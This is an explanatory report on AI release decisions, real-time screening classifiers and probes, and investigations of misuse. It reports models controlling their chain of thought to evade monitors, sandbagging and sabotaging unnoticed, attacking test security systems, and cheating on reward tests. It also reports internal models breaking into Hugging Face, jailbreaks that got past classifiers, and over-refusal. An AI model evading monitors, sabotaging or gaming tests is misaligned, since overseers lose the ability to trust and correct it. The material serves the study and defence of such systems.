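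Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This is a serious argument, because a model adds little danger when an equally dangerous one is already available. But every company can make the same argument about its competitors, and the risk then rises in small steps that each look harmless compared with the last. The policy includes some promises that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions.

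### Who can stop a launch

At OpenAI, company leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so the people with the power to stop a launch are also responsible for the company's revenue.

Google (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has the power to approve models, and that products built on them are reviewed separately. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members complements these forums. ConductAtlas reports that before a model with critical capabilities goes on general release, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

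Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Under the current version, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger the model adds to what already exists, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The Trust is a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

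These arrangements work only if a company is willing to stop a release. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks, all except those of Magic, Cohere and Nvidia. Whether companies have kept to such conditions is disputed.

The last step is publishing the system card, usually on launch day, so outsiders can criticise the decision but rarely influence it. Anthropic's risk reports can appear at other times and cover unreleased models. They also give the company's view of the overall risk, so Anthropic can say publicly that the industry's risk is too high while still going ahead with a model.

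A release decision also comes too late to prevent any harm a model does during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It concedes that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

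### Path to Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of this process at the highest threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September, the first time the company had placed a model at that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

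A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them;
- given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.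 It also combined several flaws in a protected operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

This is strong evidence of skill, but OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, and the first condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI evidently used judgement to decide whether the evidence was enough, and it chose the more cautious answer even though this was somewhat to its own disadvantage.

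The classification required OpenAI to guard against both criminals using Astra and Astra attacking something on its own. To hinder criminals, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and later investigation have to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse, roughly one in 12 in these tests. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

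OpenAI tested for the second danger with a scenario based on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had switched off Sol's production safeguards for the test, so the 56% figure does not measure how Sol behaves in ordinary use.

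Astra's clean result deserves some caution because the model is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating material there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which could reflect better behaviour, better concealment or both. OpenAI emphasises that the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it.

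The preparations took time and computing power. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and did not restart one large run until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI warned that its checks could also slow, pause or stop users' legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. A flagged task sent through the programming interface stops, which could be a serious problem for a deployer whose product runs unattended overnight. OpenAI at first opened advanced security work only to a small group of testers, and planned wider access for defenders through a programme called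 Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic faced the opposite complaint that week. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company updated its Fable and Mythos models partly because customers found that they refused requests too readily.

### Ways to release a model

Astra's release combined two approaches. Everyone could use the general model, but only selected users could use its strongest hacking abilities.

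| Who gets the model | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, through the company's servers | Wide benefit, and many users to find faults | Attackers get access on the same day as defenders |
| Verified users | Defenders can do work that would be too dangerous to offer to all | It excludes people without the right employer or papers |
| A growing share of users | The company can stop after early trouble | Small trials miss rare faults |
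| Employees only | Outsiders cannot misuse it | The public gets little benefit and little chance to inspect it |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Users can study, adapt and run it privately | The company cannot take it back |

A staged rollout gives less assurance about rare failures than it seems to. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Once millions of people use the product, the same fault may appear every day.

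Verification establishes who someone is, but that only roughly predicts what they will do, and criminals can steal a verified account. It also gives a lot of power to whoever controls the list of approved users. In June 2026, investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case government decisions about who could use new models. In the same article, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the founder Siméon Campos warned that developers might game the benchmarks such rules would depend on.

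Companies can use a model extensively without releasing it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff used an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agent tasks and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described it as one of many exploratory models and had no plans to release it. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers but not all harm, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were also internal. OpenAI believes, from later tests, that the safeguards it then used for public products would have prevented that break-in, so a model can be less closely guarded inside the company than outside it.

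### When anyone can download the weights

Most of the safeguards described so far run on the company's computers, so they don't work when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machine. The developer can't see the user's messages or search logs of them, and it can't cut off access by banning an account because the user doesn't need one. It also can't roll back the model, because it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. The user can also remove any filter that comes with the model and train away its refusals.

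A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gains the same freedom. This helps explain why 11 of the 12 frameworks METR compared include measures against theft.

Filtering the training data still offers some protection, since it leaves less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. A developer can also test the model as an attacker would use it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold. This test is more relevant than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. However, the result can go out of date as people find better training methods, and the release is permanent.

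After a developer releases a model's weights, other parties have to do more to prevent misuse. Many people use downloadable models through a hosting company, which can screen requests and close accounts much as a developer would. A licence can forbid harmful uses, though it mainly deters businesses that someone could sue. Defenders can also fix the weaknesses that a model might exploit. OpenAI argued in October 2026 that there is a short "defender's window" before strong hacking abilities become widely available, and urged governments to use it to repair insecure software. A developer can lengthen that window by offering a model on its own servers first and publishing the weights later, if at all.

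### The dispute over the strongest internal models

By late November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to Mills (2026) in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates described models far stronger than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests.

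They gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to pass them, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think that researchers can solve these problems. Others want to keep new frontier models inside the companies, or to stop training them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

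OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to the idea that internal use was a safe alternative: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. As an example, Anthropic pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security.

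The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean dozens or thousands. Worried people are also more likely to speak to a reporter. But OpenAI's own findings on Astra support part of the sources' account, because they show that a released model could evade its monitors when told to. Neither company denied in its reply that its unreleased models were hard to control.

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A pause in general release does not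 by itself stop employees from using the models, so Anthropic's objection to relying on internal use also applies to its own pause.

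## Screening requests and answers as they happen

Companies screen requests and answers as they happen, because holding back new models doesn't reduce the risks of those already in use. The screening programs have a fraction of a second to score each message. Those that use the least computing power can score every message but make more mistakes, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all combine them with slower, more accurate ones.

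### The tools

Software with a blocklist flags any message that contains a listed word or pattern. This check costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. A blocklist that includes "ricin" would flag a toxicology student's question about it and miss a request from a poisoner who never names the poison.

Matching uploads against databases of known child sexual abuse images is similarly quick, but detecting new images requires a trained classifier. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced one on 16 November 2026 that gives each unfamiliar image a score to help human reviewers decide what to examine.

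A trained text classifier usually learns from thousands of labelled examples. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it is never given the policy behind the labels, so it has to infer the rule. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

A deployer can download a gpt-oss-safeguard model, give it a written policy and a message, and get back a verdict with the reasoning behind it. If the verdict is wrong, staff can reword the policy the same day. Working from a written policy is useful when a harm is new or a company has too few examples to train a classifier. The policy still has to be well written, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules.

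In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% on a test that applied several policies to each text. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool OpenAI based these models on, scored 52.2%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, because a model got credit only if it was right about every policy. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than these models.

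Reasoning about every message takes a lot of computation. In some launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. To reduce this, it uses small classifiers to pick out messages about subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. Sometimes the reasoner runs while the model is answering, so the user doesn't wait and OpenAI can still intervene.

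A probe reuses calculations that the main model has already made. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on a mid-sized Google model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

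Even a probe can cause delay. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) timed a more elaborate probe that the developer Reflection AI built for its Beam model. With 64 simultaneous users, the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds when the probe shared the model's processors, and total output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own processor cut that loss to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

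A probe also fits only one version of one model. Developers often compress or retrain a model after release, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes remain reliable after such changes. The Frontier Model Forum says developers generally need to retrain probes for each new version, though this can be quick.

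| Tool | Added cost | Added delay | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist | Almost none | Almost none | Fixed words and code patterns |
| Matching known files | Very low | Very short | Known child sexual abuse images |
| Trained classifier | Low to moderate | Short; some score an answer as it appears | Common harms with many labelled examples |
| Language model with a written policy | High | Longest | New or subtle rules; second checks |
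| Probe | Close to none | Often under a tenth of a second | First check on all traffic |

### Why most flags can be wrong

Three rates describe how well any of these tools works:

- detection rate = harmful messages flagged ÷ all harmful messages
- false positive rate = harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages
- precision = harmful messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

A tool can do well on the first two measures and still have very low precision, because harmful messages are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service handles a billion messages a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful messages and 0.1% of the rest. A second check then examines every flagged message and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

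| Stage | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | – |
| After the classifier | 9,500 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 8,550 | about 10,000 | 46% |

With the classifier alone, reviewers would open about 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Reviewing the million flags at five minutes each would take more than 10,000 eight-hour shifts a day. The second check cuts this to fewer than 200 shifts, but it discards 950 harmful messages that the classifier found, so the overall detection rate drops to 85.5%.

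The 46% figure holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same alarming words, the second might keep 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, and precision would be only 8%. This is a reason to pair different kinds of tool. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did.

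Precision also depends on who uses the product. The same classifier would reach about 91% precision on a service where one message in 100 was harmful. If a company advertises a precision figure from such a service, or from a test set full of harmful examples, that figure is a poor guide to how the tool would perform on ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's new image classifier shows how much a lower false positive rate can help. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reported that in early tests with partner companies, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, and that its flags were twice as likely to be correct. These results are consistent, because catching the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52). But the share of correct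 flags could have doubled from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, which would mean very different workloads for reviewers.

### Moving the threshold

A classifier scores a request or answer, and the company flags those that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people.

Alfano and colleagues set two thresholds for each of several programs. The higher threshold flagged at most 1% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, and the lower one at most 5%. They tested both thresholds on 1,000 harmful requests about computer attacks and 750 harmless security questions. The table gives the results for their probe and for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model with a written policy.

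| Program and threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, higher threshold | 67.6% | 2.0% |
| Probe, lower threshold | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3, higher threshold | 57.6% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3, lower threshold | 75.5% | 2.9% |

Lowering the probe's threshold caught 111 more harmful requests and wrongly flagged 28 more harmless ones. The change looks worthwhile on these counts only because the test contained more harmful requests than harmless ones. In the hypothetical service above, if all harmless traffic resembled these security questions, the same change would catch about 1,100 more harmful messages a day but wrongly flag 37 million more harmless ones.

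The probe also flagged more harmless requests than expected from its calibration, because these short questions differed from the long agent sessions used to set the thresholds. A company therefore has to recheck its thresholds on live traffic.

Google uses two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that lets low-scoring messages through, flags high-scoring ones, and sends only those in between to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

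### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a real-time screening system. Its constitutional classifiers are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden subjects, separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. It might allow an explanation of household chemicals and forbid advice on purifying restricted ones.

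*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. A language model wrote requests and answers for each subject on the list, and software reworded and translated them to add variety. Anthropic trained two classifiers on the results. One screened requests, and the other scored answers token by token and could stop them partway. To cover a new danger, staff could edit the list and generate new examples.

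Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any question in a field. A universal jailbreak matters because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need help with most of them. The testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

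The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which refused more than 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and required 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of human attacks had tested the prototype, not this version. A bug bounty later produced one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

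The first version scored requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that is recognisable only when the two appear together. In the later version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer in the context of the request. This took 50% more computation, so they added a lighter classifier to screen traffic first. In the final system, a probe does this first screening. It scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% to the larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

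| System | Computing cost (first version's design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version's design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. There is less evidence that security improved. One serious flaw in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to show which system is stronger. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak against the last two systems, but experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find some against the two classifiers in sequence.

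Anthropic describes the final refusal rate, about 0.05%, as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. It is only about a third below the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design, and slightly above the rate of the system just before it. These rates are all low, but at a billion messages a day, even 0.05% would mean 500,000 refusals.

### Results from other developers

At the lower threshold, Reflection AI's probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3 detected 72.7% of the harmful passages. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because Reflection trained it for this one task, using labels from the same automated process that judged the test, and left out passages that the process could not label conclusively.

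Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. This was an easier test than Anthropic's because the attacker had never faced the probe and could not adapt to it.

Google makes more cautious claims about determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, though the findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini. Their weighted error score combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates.

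### What happens after a flag

Refusal is the simplest response and suits requests with no plausible innocent purpose. Explaining a refusal helps an honest user rephrase, but it also lets an attacker learn what the system will not allow.

When a request mixes harmless and dangerous parts, a partial answer is appropriate, but the system must be able to identify which part caused the flag. Reflection AI therefore trained its probe on short passages, so it can flag a harmful request and then let a harmless reply through. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner sorts answers into detailed categories to help determine the best response.

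A company can also pass the conversation to a more cautious model. The user still gets an answer, so a false positive does less harm, but the answer may be worse. Users may not understand why the quality has changed unless the company tells them about the switch.

Ending the chat stops a user from trying one wording after another. But it is a harsh response to a false positive, especially when an agent is halfway through a long task, and it could leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

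Human review takes minutes or days, so the company must either hold a flagged answer until the review is finished or release it in the meantime. Holding answers is practical only when flags are rare. Releasing them gives up the main advantage of real-time screening, although the reviewer can still act against the account.

Companies can combine these responses. ChatGPT now warns users who seek sexual material involving children, directs them to specialised support and suspends their accounts for 24 hours. Repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently.

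When an answer appears word by word, the timing of screening matters because the company cannot take back what the user has already read. In Reflection AI's tests, the software released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the 405 invited testers attacked Anthropic's prototype, an error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. For a while the error looked like a successful universal jailbreak, though the classifier had worked correctly.

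### What screening misses

Scoring requests and answers together helps detect a harmful task that a user has split into harmless-looking messages within one conversation. It doesn't help when the pieces come from separate accounts, so companies also search stored conversations later.

Anthropic has an inexpensive way to choose which conversations to examine. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude rate the safety of each conversation right after replying. The ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The ratings come too late to block the answer, but since June 2026 they have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

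Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two methods that had got past the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other. This loss of accuracy offers some protection, but the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

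Long chats make detection harder. If a probe averages its scores over a long conversation, a short harmful passage barely changes the result. Google's researchers found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and got better results from designs that use the highest scores instead of an overall average. Those designs can produce more false alarms in long chats, because every extra passage is another chance for one. If each passage had a 0.1% chance of a false flag and the errors were unrelated, a session of 500 passages would have a 39% chance of at least one.

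Reflection AI's probe and the language models it was compared with all performed worse as sessions grew longer. Only 29 test sessions reached the greatest length, and their content differed from that of the shorter sessions, so length may not explain the whole decline.

Protection may also be weaker in languages with less training data. OpenAI gave the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model a general knowledge test in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. A model that understands Yoruba less well will probably also misjudge more Yoruba messages, though the test didn't measure how well the model detects harm. Translating training examples, as Anthropic did, should help.

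### Wrongful refusals

Over-refusal means declining requests that the company's own rules allow. It most affects people whose work involves dangerous subjects. For example, a doctor might ask what dose of a drug is fatal, a virologist how a pathogen spreads, and a security engineer trying to stop an attack might ask how it works. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful hacking requests closely resemble common defensive ones.

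The test results support this. At the same lower threshold, Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions but 5.7% of harmless security questions. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

An average refusal rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose a system refuses 0.05% of all messages, and toxicologists send one message in 1,000. If every refusal fell on them, the system would refuse half of their requests. Companies could reveal such problems by publishing refusal rates for particular professions or subjects alongside the overall figure.

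Better training data can reduce over-refusal. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to list allowed subjects as well as forbidden ones, so that the classifier learns to tell them apart. A second check also helps, because the first can then flag doubtful cases without causing a refusal.

Some professionals need answers that the general public should not get, so no single threshold can serve both groups. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could give verified medical researchers a version of a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. But verification takes time, and a doctor treating a poisoned patient may have only an ordinary account.

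## Finding misuse afterwards and closing accounts

Companies search stored logs to find misuse that doesn't show in any single conversation, which even a very good real-time classifier would miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio told users that everyone they met was human, but Claude was playing about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 real people talked with more than 4,700 of these fake profiles. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play because the false advertising and the payments happened outside the conversation.

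### From stored logs to a closed account

Stored logs let a company check messages again after screening. When investigators learn of a new trick, they can search for it in any earlier conversations they still hold. They can also run programs that would be too slow to use while someone waits for an answer. Sidhu and colleagues describe developers passing flagged conversations to more demanding classifiers and periodically running other monitors over collected logs.

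The extra time for reviewing activity afterwards helps most when each request looks ordinary on its own. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents, as many honest buyers do. Taken together, the requests showed an attempt to bring European goods into Russia through companies in China and Hong Kong, and the manager described this in briefings as a way around trade controls.

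Analysts also group related accounts. One person in Bangladesh used Claude to write fabricated political news, rotating through 29 accounts partly to avoid detection. But the person's program always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, a pattern that investigators can look for in other accounts. Shared network addresses are a weaker clue, since many unrelated people may use the same commercial VPN (a service that hides a user's location).

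Stolen access makes grouping harder. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let software call a model. The hacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' rightful owners, so closing the accounts would have cut off those owners too.

Human investigators then work out who is behind a group of accounts and what they want. In one case they linked about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account and traced the operation to a French advertising agency. The sites shared hosting and had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Much of that evidence was on the public web, which a classifier doesn't scan.

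Investigators try to close all of an operation's accounts, because the operator can keep using any they miss. A well-funded operator may return even after losing them all. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore looks for familiar behaviour in new accounts. It also asks some suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail.

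Investigators share some evidence with other companies and with authorities, and use the rest to improve the company's own safeguards. Anthropic, for example, recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Investigations can also uncover failures that do not show up in refusal statistics. In a case linked to Chinese police, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, which would have counted as a success, but the user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target.

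### Four investigations

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic still investigated. It did so because the application presented the researchers as civilians, while a military institute would host the work.

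Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform relayed their requests through American infrastructure and hid the content by using a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relays, and informed governments and other AI companies.

The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using new subscriptions under different identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to models that refused less. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the virus project's research documents. The classifier had worked as intended on the original request, but the ban barely slowed the operator down. The main benefit of the investigation was that Anthropic learned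 how the researchers were getting access and that their project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

An investigation found that a group in northern Yemen had gained more from the model. The group used Claude's coding tool in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They gave several copies of Claude different jobs, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They also hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all.

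The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours the group was asking Claude what went wrong. Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons work and banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude.

A ban has the same limit whenever the user has finished building something. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to develop a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from developing the platform further with Claude, but it didn't affect the platform's use, because the platform runs on local models.

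Anthropic learned of a third operation from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside project that investigates Russian influence. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic was producing propaganda for a local radio station and presenting it as the work of Central African journalists. Claude wrote scripts and posts, and also employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also scored employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political bias in the scoring, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

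Claude did refuse to name real people as militants, so the user switched to anonymous sources. Being named could have exposed those people to action by the security forces. Anthropic removed the account and built automated checks for similar behaviour. By then the station was broadcasting the material every day on FM radio, so the operation reached a real audience, unlike most of the influence campaigns in the report.

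OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. A chatbot built on OpenAI's models posed as a flirtatious receptionist and directed the men to the messaging app Telegram, where workers persuaded them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks".

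The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and writing daily reports estimating how much more each victim could be made to pay. One user who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". The messages suggested that the network was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify either claim. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one customer that used its programming interface. OpenAI doesn't explain how it first noticed the network.

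Another case in the same report shows how hard it is to tell whether a safeguard prevented harm. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

### What the published cases leave out

Companies select these cases, so they show that a kind of misuse exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This larger sample includes only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so it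 would probably leave out an attacker whom Anthropic stopped after two messages.

Investigators may also be more likely to catch careless people. Several Iranian users in Anthropic's report hid their location with VPNs and then told Claude where they worked. A more disciplined group would leave less evidence. Anthropic argues that openly harmful biology requests often come from less sophisticated people, since skilled people can make each request look beneficial.

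The reports don't show how much misuse the companies missed, though there is a small clue. Of the nine influence operations Anthropic found, two came to light through tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner and the other from OpenAI, which had seen banned users return to its own platform. Anthropic's monitoring had evidently not caught these two first. A company could measure its misses more directly by having testers run realistic fake operations and counting how many its investigators found.

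Estimates of harm are uncertain too, because much of the evidence comes from the offenders. A Turkish firm's software for manipulating Malaysian politics recorded millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't check the figure. Scammers and propagandists have reasons to exaggerate their success to bosses and clients.

The companies also have interests of their own. In its report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese competitors of copying Claude. The report's biology cases support storing customers' data and checking their identities, and Anthropic had already begun requiring some customers to let it store their conversations. These interests don't make the findings false, but outsiders can't see the conversations behind them, so they have to take much of the evidence on trust.

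One exercise in the report comes closer to measuring how common a problem is. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have both beneficial and harmful uses. The exercise covered only users Anthropic could link to those institutions.

### Bans and appeals

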